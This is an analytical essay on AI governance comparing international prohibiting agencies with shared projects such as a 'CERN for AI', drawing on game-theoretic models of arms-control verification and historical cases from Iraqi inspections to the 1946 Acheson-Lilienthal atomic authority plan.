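# Why a global agency that prohibits is less likely to form than a shared international project

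## The argument and the two kinds of institution it compares

Some technologies can do harm far beyond the country that builds them. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may become another. Governments can respond together by creating an international body that restricts what each of them does. They can also pool money and staff to build something jointly, as European governments did when they founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A recurring argument in AI governance is that a joint project is easier to arrange, because states join a common undertaking more readily than they accept limits on themselves.

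If that is right, it is relevant to where diplomats and campaigners should put their effort. But the institution that governments find easiest to create may not be the one that reduces the danger most.

### The institutions and some vocabulary

A prohibiting agency is an international body with authority to forbid or limit activities inside states and to check that the states comply. A shared project is an effort by several states to build or run something that they fund and govern together. A mixed institution gives its members a shared benefit and also limits what they may do on their own.

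Suppose forty households live around a lake and their motorboats are fouling the water. They could hire a warden with the power to forbid motorboats and inspect boathouses (a prohibiting agency). They could pay jointly for a ferry without restricting motorboats (a shared project). Or they could run the ferry only for households that give up their motorboats (a mixed institution).

Clean water in the lake is what economists call a public good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from anyone else. A household that keeps its motorboat while the other thirty-nine give up theirs can still swim in the cleaner water. This is free riding, which means benefiting, without contributing, from what others pay for or give up. A seat on the ferry is a club good, because the operator can turn away households that have not paid. Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping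 it. The ferry needs little verification, since a missing payment shows up in the accounts. The warden needs a lot, and some households may mind the inspections more than the ban. But the ferry alone does not clean the lake, which stays dirty if people ride the ferry all week and still take their motorboats out on Sundays.

Writers on AI make a similar distinction. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) separate research, development and diffusion from rulemaking and enforcement. They describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or distribute cutting-edge systems, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. A full prohibiting agency would go further. For example, under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*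 (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training.

Ho and colleagues list getting states to take part as a key challenge for the Governance Organization, but the problems they list for the Collaborative are different, mainly how to spread a technology that also has harmful uses. This fits the argument only loosely, because they do not compare how likely each body is to form. They also speculate that collectively developing frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) could draw states into a governance regime, an arrangement that would mix the two kinds of institution.

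The phrase "CERN for AI" can refer to either a shared project or a mixed institution. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify it as an "International Monopoly", in which a single body keeps exclusive control of a dangerous technology and deters others from entering. A joint laboratory that left its members free to run competing programmes would be only a shared project. An exclusivity clause, which bars members from running rival projects or requires them to limit those projects, would make it a mixed institution, and members would give up much more by joining.

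### The argument in premises

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A shared project offers each state that joins something it wants and could not get as cheaply, or at all, by itself.
2. A prohibition takes away an option that a state has or may want later.
3. States guard their freedom of action, above all where military power is at stake, and they cannot be sure that rivals will keep a promise to hold back.
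4. No authority above states can make them join, so an institution forms only if enough of the states that matter choose it.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, a shared project forms more easily than a prohibiting agency.

Game theory explains more exactly why restraint is harder for a state than a joint task, but readers can challenge the premises without it.

The promise of a gain is most convincing for expensive science with little military value. Members share a cost that none of them wants to bear alone, and they lose little if their partners learn the same things. But if a technology might decide a war, a government that expects to develop it first on its own has a reason to stay out. One that joins may worry that its partners will use the results in a secret national programme. So the record of scientific collaborations does not automatically apply to AI, and the conclusion depends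 heavily on the qualifier "other things being equal".

It also matters which states lose the option. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that non-proliferation regimes, which keep a technology from spreading beyond the states that already have it, are much easier to set up than other multilateral arrangements. Powerful states like these regimes because they protect their lead, and some, such as export controls, do not need the consent of the countries they restrict. But Emery-Xu and colleagues could not find a clear example of major powers restricting their own development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. The premise about lost options is therefore strong when major powers would be limiting themselves, but weak when they would be limiting only other states.

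In the same work, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that powerful states tend to fear international monopolies as well as caps on technology, because a rival might cheat or capture the institution. A shared project may therefore lose most of its advantage in getting started if it has to be exclusive to be of any use.

Sources disagree about how much the option is worth. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States, China and others invest so heavily in AI because of its potential to amplify a state's power. The page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone, so a government that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead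 and would want a treaty out of fear for its own people.

The reply is logically sound, since nobody would make sacrifices to keep an option they regard as suicide, but it requires governments to hold that belief. A workable ban also covers activities that are not themselves lethal. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of superintelligence, proposes thresholds above which training would be monitored or prohibited. It also proposes restricting some research, because better algorithms and hardware keep making it easier to build something dangerous. A state could fully share the fear and still think these limits would restrict some useful work.

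A state may also resist inspection even when it has no plan to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, applies its intrusive checks largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. Inspection of AI is harder to accept where it involves cyber weapons. An inspector can count a state's shells without making them less explosive, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it.

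### Three claims that tend to run together

The premises support the claim that shared projects form more often, or with less trouble, than prohibitions do. They don't show that shared projects last better or reduce the danger more. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), tentatively calls such a project "the most desirable feasible proposal". That phrase combines a judgement about feasibility with one about benefit, and somebody could accept one and reject the other.

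Durability is hard to test because governments sign the prohibitions they find acceptable. If they mostly ban weapons they have little use for, those bans may last for decades with little sacrifice, and their record will be a poor guide to a ban on something governments badly want. Shared projects pose a similar problem. A programme can start easily because its members have promised little, then lose them as costs rise.

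*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) is a useful starting point for the safety claim. A fast takeoff is a very rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and an existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Dewey supposes that each AI project carries some of this risk, so the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the risky period. In the simplest version, every project has the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe, and the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a hundred projects is about 37 per cent.

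Adding one careful international laboratory to those hundred projects helps only if the laboratory replaces other projects, makes them safer, or produces something that ends the risky period. A prohibiting agency would act on *n* directly if it worked, though that is very uncertain. This difference shows why an institution can be more likely to form but do less for safety.

### How much of the argument appears in early writing on AI

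Pessimism about prohibition appears early. Optimism about shared projects is much harder to find.

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) argued that it was infeasible to relinquish AI or regulate the kinds people might think harmful. McGinnis thought AI was so central to modern military power that holding back would empower the worst nations on earth. The paper instead proposed government support for "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not endanger humans, so that it would emerge before more dangerous kinds. This is half of the argument, because it favours building over forbidding but does not propose an international project to do the building.

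Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) make a more detailed case against a prohibiting agency in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They consider a United Nations agency modelled on the IAEA and note that when the IAEA fails, an international coalition has to fall back on sanctions or military intervention. Because an AI agency would need much tighter and faster control, they judge that it would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" designed to contain AI, with the power to use force, possibly including cyber weapons or even nuclear weapons. They expect little or no support for a body that could destroy AI laboratories "based only on theory". They see a chance for such an agency only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus with machine-learning abilities that hacks hundreds of airplanes and crashes them into nuclear power plants.

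Whether an inspectorate must become a world government depends on how quickly a violator could do irreparable damage, and Turchin and colleagues assert the need for speed more than they demonstrate it. If dangerous AI requires large data centres and scarce chips, inspectors might have months to notice a violation. Turchin and colleagues discuss limiting access to scarce inputs, and count around 200 chip factories worldwide, but hold that such limits would also require a global authority. Their conclusion looks right for an agency that must stop a small hidden project within days, but less clearly so for one that watches a limited number of very large sites.

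Their paper also lists an "AI CERN" as one way collective effort might produce a first powerful AI. It would be an international collaboration to create an "AI Nanny", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's term for a general AI somewhat above human level, connected to worldwide surveillance, that keeps things under control while people work out how to build something better safely. In its most modest form, the Nanny is a surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The shared project in their list would therefore build the means of enforcing a prohibition, so it would face the same difficulties as the prohibition.

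Turchin and colleagues conclude that the world lacks the coordination to create an AI Nanny. They write that it may need a united world government, which is unlikely to appear peacefully under current conditions, though most countries might give up sovereignty to the United Nations if the risks became highly visible. They set nearly the same condition for the prohibiting agency. They allow that an expensive international project, comparable to the Human Genome Project, might produce a partly general AI, but add that the opportunity may already be gone because many large companies run their own projects and the hardware and research are widely available.

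They come closer to the argument when they note that one actor can speed up AI development locally, while slowing it down "would require global cooperation, and so is less probable". This asymmetry is real, but it compares one actor speeding up with everyone slowing down. A project that several governments fund and run also needs cooperation, so the remark explains why national programmes are more likely to form than prohibitions but doesn't show that shared projects are.

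Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses collaboration mostly in terms of its benefits. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom expected collaboration to soften a race in which every side sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning, and to spread the gains more fairly. He was cautious about feasibility, because an international AI project might need nearly unattainable security, with the work almost completely isolated from the rest of the world. States would find it easiest to share while nobody knew who stood to gain most, but at that stage few people would see the project as important. For the time being, Bostrom suggested a norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In comments reproduced on the same page, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that a highly secretive international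 effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long, incremental slog.

Dewey named international coordination as one of four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. The other three rely on a decisive technological advantage or on powerful AI itself. Dewey did not rank joint building above prohibition, and later work has not settled the order. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or a monopoly is most feasible for AI. They think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

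### Choosing cases to test it

Because the texts say so little, the argument has to rest on what governments have done with other technologies. Looking only at famous collaborations would bias the result, so the comparison also needs prohibitions, mixtures of the two, and some failures. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor are shared projects. The bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests are prohibitions with uneven records. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the prohibition people most often cite as a success. The IAEA together with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixture, and so was Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority would also have been a mixture, but governments never adopted it.

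This selection favours technologies with military or large commercial value, since those most resemble AI. It cannot show how often institutions form, because many ideas are abandoned before anyone writes a treaty and leave little trace. The cases can show whether the reasons in the premises influenced states' decisions. Those reasons concern what each state stood to gain, which option it gave up, whether it had a substitute, and how it could check on the others.

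## Why a limit asks more of a state than a shared task

No authority can make states join a shared project or a ban, so both depend on countries finding it worthwhile to take part. The economist Scott Barrett has tried to explain why some kinds of cooperation meet this condition more easily.

### Five kinds of global public good

Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods, the ones that reach every country, into five types according to whose effort determines the supply. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the scheme, and its main entries are:

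| Type | What supply depends on | Examples | Do countries need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country, or by several acting together | Asteroid defence, knowledge, geoengineering | Yes, if they provide it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Sometimes | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
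| Aggregate effort | Everybody's efforts added up | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or for oil tankers | No | No, but enough countries have to join |

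The argument that shared projects form more easily rests on the difference between a single best effort, such as a laboratory shared by several countries, and mutual restraint, which a prohibiting agency exists to secure. A ban would be easier if money were the only problem, because countries that refrain from testing bombs have no construction costs to divide. But a ban needs enforcement, and Barrett thinks enforcing a ban is harder than sharing costs.

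In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that when cooperation produces a total gain, countries can divide the costs so that each is better off, if necessary by paying one another. But nobody can make them stick to the agreement, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must prefer joining to staying out and complying to cheating. In slides on climate negotiations, Barrett (2016) describes the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

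Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains when countries will pay for a best effort. If the country with the most to gain would gain more than the full cost, it will probably provide the result alone, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If no single country would gain that much but their combined gains exceed the cost, they have to coordinate their contributions. Barrett puts CERN and the ITER fusion project in this group and expects such projects to go ahead usually. Coordination is easier for a particle collider because it is useless until complete, whereas a country can cut its emissions by slightly less than it promised and still enjoy nearly the same climate.

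The same chapter explains why restraint gets harder as more countries take part. To deter defection, a threat of punishment has to be both severe and credible. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them goes back to polluting, the other will do the same. When many countries share a resource, those that resume polluting to punish one defector also harm themselves. They may prefer to carry on without the defector, as other countries did with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to ratify it.

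One objection to the category of mutual restraint comes from Anomaly (2009), who criticises Barrett in a review of *Why Cooperate?* for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argues that the idea of a global public good is useful for identifying results that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views, whereas many people are undecided about cloning or would welcome it. The same objection applies to a ban on advanced AI while governments disagree about whether the technology is dangerous. They would be arguing about whether they want the ban before they reached the problem of enforcing it.

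### The difference in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real project or weapon.

Two states consider building a laboratory that costs 10, which they would split evenly. Each state that pays would get a benefit of 8, and a state that doesn't pay would get nothing. Joining yields 8 − 5 = 3, staying out yields 0, and building the laboratory alone yields 8 − 10 = −2, so both join. A contract that takes effect only once both have signed assures each state that the other has committed before it spends anything. Afterwards neither has a reason to cheat, since a state that stops paying also stops benefiting.

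If the results leaked to everyone, free riding would become possible. Suppose a third state also values the laboratory at 8. Only two states need to pay, and each of the three would rather receive 8 for nothing than pay and end up with 3. They may argue for years over who pays. But a state can free ride only while two others are paying, which limits how much free riding can occur.

Suppose two states consider banning a weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 5, and if both race to build it, each gets 2. A state that cheats without being caught gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. If neither can check on the other, each does better by cheating, because it gets 8 instead of 5 if the other complies and 2 instead of 0 if it doesn't. In this situation, known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2, although both would prefer 5.

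Inspection can change the outcome. Suppose each side has a probability *p* of catching the other cheating, and a cheater who is caught gets only 2 because the other side starts racing too. On average, cheating is worth 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 6*p*. Honest restraint is worth 5, so restraint holds only if *p* is at least 0.5.

Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the ban. Suppose these exposed secrets lower each side's payoff by 4*p*. An honest state now gets 5 − 4*p*. A cheater loses the same 4*p*, so the minimum *p* is still 0.5. But the deal also has to be better than racing without inspectors, which is worth 2, and it is better only up to *p* = 0.75. The two states can therefore choose any level of inspection between 0.5 and 0.75.

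If the loss from exposure is 8*p* instead, the maximum falls to 0.375, which is below the minimum, so no deal is possible even if both governments sincerely want the ban. The laboratory did not have this problem because neither state needed to inspect the other.

### Why states do not simply let inspectors in

The idea of a minimum and a maximum comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Coe and Vaynman note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, even though rivals could often settle their disputes on the same terms without paying to arm. People usually explain the failure to agree by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse to give that access.

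In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B bargain over a set of disputed issues in repeated rounds. In each round, A either makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to spend *k* on trying to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and both states can see when it does. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman assume that B would choose to arm if there were no deal, because new weapons would force A to make better offers.

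Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with more generous offers. In what they call a closed deal, A relies on its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites. This kind of deal can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. *W* is what conflict is worth to B once it has the new weapons, and *V* is what B gets if A punishes it, so the temptation is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. *S* is the surplus the two states create by avoiding arming and conflict, and A can use it to reward B. The bracket is the chance that A finds out, either because B succeeds or because A detects a failed attempt. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

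This minimum rises with how fast B could arm and how much the weapons would shift the balance of power. A total ban therefore needs more monitoring than a cap. In Coe and Vaynman's example, limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating would shift the balance further if the agreed number were zero.

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over records. But this may also show A where B is weak. An open deal therefore also has to meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that A would do better to use the information to attack or outbuild B than to keep the bargain. A may intend to keep the bargain when it signs, but it cannot bind itself to do so. The security requirement sets the maximum τ, and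 a deal is possible only if the minimum τ lies below it.

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however quickly B could build it. With close enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. But their model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. They expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

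States could often be fairly sure that their rivals will hold back if they were allowed to inspect them closely enough, but the rivals have reasons to refuse. How strong those reasons are depends on the weapon and on what is kept near it. Making the material for a nuclear bomb is slow and takes a few large plants. Assembling a bomb from that material is a small job that might be done at any of dozens of military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them and would see a great deal besides bomb assembly.

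### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three very different rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein's government had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which its own intelligence could not provide. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders discovered what remained only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

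Inspectors would have had to go almost everywhere in Iraq. But the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the presidential palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at such sites. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. High-level American officials took its obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

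Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime. That seems too strong, because it assumes that disarmament would have satisfied Washington, whose support for coup plots suggests that it also wanted Saddam gone. The case better supports the narrower claim that a government may shut inspectors out even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

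Between the world wars, the same governments agreed to limit one kind of weapon and failed to agree on others, which makes for a cleaner comparison. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without requiring inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about a new one. Small violations of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but they didn't matter much.

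Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that close inspection could verify such limits, and France insisted on it. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, giving the French reason to doubt Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

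Broad bans can be easier to check than narrow ones, but states have to give up more. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, might have needed no inspectors but would have meant giving up the vehicles' value to the civilian economy. The naval limits held back competition in large warships for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them.

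The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limits in the later SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which let each side check the limits without inspectors.

Satellites could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

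In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all land-based missiles of this class. Both governments accepted that some violations might escape detection in exchange for revealing much less to each other.

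Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows how much of history their cases cover, not the share of arming that the inspection problem caused. They claim only that the problem is common enough to account for a substantial portion of the failures. Three settings picked for variety cannot show how often some other obstacle would have blocked a deal anyway.

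They also suggest ways to ease the problem. Better sensors reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies are easier to watch from outside. A third party could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying, which is roughly what a prohibiting agency would do. That could remove the conflict between transparency and security, but only if both sides trusted the agency to be impartial and to keep spies out, and the Iraqi case shows how hard that can be.

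### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies states can agree to limit. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they compare technologies on two features that vary. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a limit needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors would learn about a state's other military and economic activities.

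They classify 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. The technology creates few obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships. States avoid intrusive inspection and often rely on their own intelligence. |
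| Hard to tell military from civilian | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. States may need intrusive inspection, but it reveals little else. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft after 1970. Agreements almost never form. |

Nuclear technology shows why states can still accept demanding inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only close inspection can show which it is doing. But a rival who inspects a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

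Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and poor visibility a "dead zone". The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it, so outsiders would have had to examine the spacecraft closely to tell which it was built for. But by the 1980s both superpowers depended on satellites for much of their military activity, and American officials did not want inspectors near them. AI software also seems to combine many uses with poor visibility, although large data centres are easier to see.

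The evidence for the dead zone is suggestive, but it comes from only five episodes. One of them produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. That is reasonable if the question is whether the ban could be checked, but the convention also shows that states will sometimes sign a prohibition even when nobody can verify it.

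Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch sites, but it could not tell space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and facilities. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. In Vaynman and Volpe's account, the agreement became possible because the missiles had become easier to recognise, independently of any improvement in satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since a good photograph helps only if the missiles and space rockets in it look different. But they have different implications for other technologies, because governments can pay for better sensors, but a weapon that looks like civilian equipment may continue to do so.

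### When rivals agree anyway

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so restraint that both sides chose freely is even rarer.

Vaynman's book argues that agreements become more likely when political change in one country makes a rival less certain of that country's intentions, a path Vaynman calls "risking". Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, and so sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader or a domestic crisis in the rival country lowers that estimate towards 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided that it includes intrusive monitoring.

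Uncertainty can also lead friendlier states towards a treaty. If two governments are confident that neither wants to cheat, they may hold back informally, without monitoring. When one becomes less predictable, they have a reason to write the arrangement down and exchange some information. Vaynman calls this hedging. Hedging and risking both lead states without a formal agreement to make one, but only risking requires heavy inspection.

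The INF Treaty fits the first of these accounts. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The Soviets saw a president weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal and by losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty. We can't tell from this case how much they mattered compared with the new inspection methods, because both arrived at about the same time. If Vaynman is right, the prospects for a ban change with politics even when the weapon stays the same, so an attempt that fails under one government may succeed under the next.

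### Bans that need little policing

A ban is harder to achieve the more states want what it forbids. In the invented example, if undetected cheating is worth 6 instead of 8, the minimum chance of detection drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The more damaging inspections were acceptable up to 0.375, so a deal is possible even with them. If cheating is worth 5 or less, no state gains by it and the ban needs no inspectors.

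States with little wish to cheat do sometimes make formal agreements with light monitoring, as in Vaynman's account of hedging, so their case matters to the question of which institutions form. Coe and Vaynman set the case aside as uninteresting because states that do not want to arm do not need a deal, which makes sense for a theory of arms races.

Some bans are also easy to check, however tempting the weapon is. AI Impacts, following Barrett, cites the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when nuclear powers fought countries that had none. A state might gain a lot by breaking the taboo, but it couldn't do so secretly. A ban on using a weapon can therefore require much less inspection than a ban on owning it.

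Restraint can also be common. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, notes that most states have legally renounced nuclear weapons, even though doing so is risky for every state because nobody can predict the future security environment. Many of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and stood to gain if their neighbours also went without.

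### Projects that give their members a weapon

Partners in the invented laboratory may also fear one another's secret programmes. Suppose that one member can secretly turn the results into a weapon. If it does, it gets 7 instead of 3, and its partner drops to −5. If the partner finds out in time, it closes the laboratory and both get 0. Honest membership is the better choice only if 3 is at least 7(1 − *p*), so the probability of detection, *p*, must be at least about 0.57. With these numbers, the laboratory needs slightly more policing than the original ban did.

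Civilian projects have caused this kind of alarm before. Vaynman and Volpe describe Soviet fears that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow or attack Soviet satellites. In the anti-satellite talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. This shows that a civilian purpose may not reassure a rival when the same machine could serve a military one, although the Shuttle was a national programme and so does not show how partners in a joint one would behave.

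AI Impacts divides the problem of safe superintelligence the same way, for a future in which governments lead its development. Working out how to make such a system safe takes a single best effort, and some country would probably make a serious attempt if there were no race. Keeping countries from using the finished system to benefit themselves at the expense of others takes mutual restraint. A joint laboratory could do the technical work, but each member would still need some assurance about how the others would use the result.

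States outside the project would have their own reasons for concern. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. The paper suggests that the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A project run by several allies could look just as threatening to a rival they had left out, and the allies might have to offer that rival similar assurances before it would let the project proceed without interference.

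## The failed 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Within six months its government had proposed that a United Nations body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, including in the United States. The plan combined a ban on national atomic weapons with a joint enterprise to mine uranium, run reactors and do research. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge such schemes much more radical than anything else diplomats were seriously discussing at the time. The joint enterprise should have helped the plan if shared benefits make states more willing to accept limits, but governments never created the authority.

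### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the United States could protect itself under international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

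*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, describes how a group of five began with the obvious idea of having countries outlaw atomic bombs and international inspectors check that they complied. After several weeks of study, all five agreed that this would not give security.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report starts from the overlap between peaceful and military nuclear work. If every country may mine uranium and run reactors, and promises only not to make weapons, an inspector who finds a reactor doesn't know whether anyone is breaking the treaty, because that depends on whether the owner puts the reactor's plutonium into bombs.

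Inspection would also be an enormous job, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough and inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

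Barnard and colleagues also worried that the inspectors would fall behind the technology. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but later plants might be smaller and use less. Inspectors can't search effectively for a plant that works on a principle they have never heard of. If they only audit others, they learn about a new method after the operators do, and may never learn about it if the operators hide it. The best scientists and engineers also wouldn't want the work, because they would find policing a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency with nothing constructive to do would therefore get weaker staff and know less each year about what it was looking for.

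A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme, even if it signed the ban in good faith.

### An authority that would own the mines

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from individual countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make bomb material, and it would be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, under licence where necessary. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope intended to make it unusable in bombs. Barnard and his fellow consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the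 Authority's own plants.

If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. An inspector then has to notice an unauthorized operation, which is much easier than showing that somebody is misusing a lawful one. The scheme depended on the fact that every chain reaction needs uranium and rich deposits occur in relatively few places. Barnard and colleagues hoped that only raw materials would need systematic, large-scale inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the monopoly would lower the minimum amount of monitoring that a deal needs.

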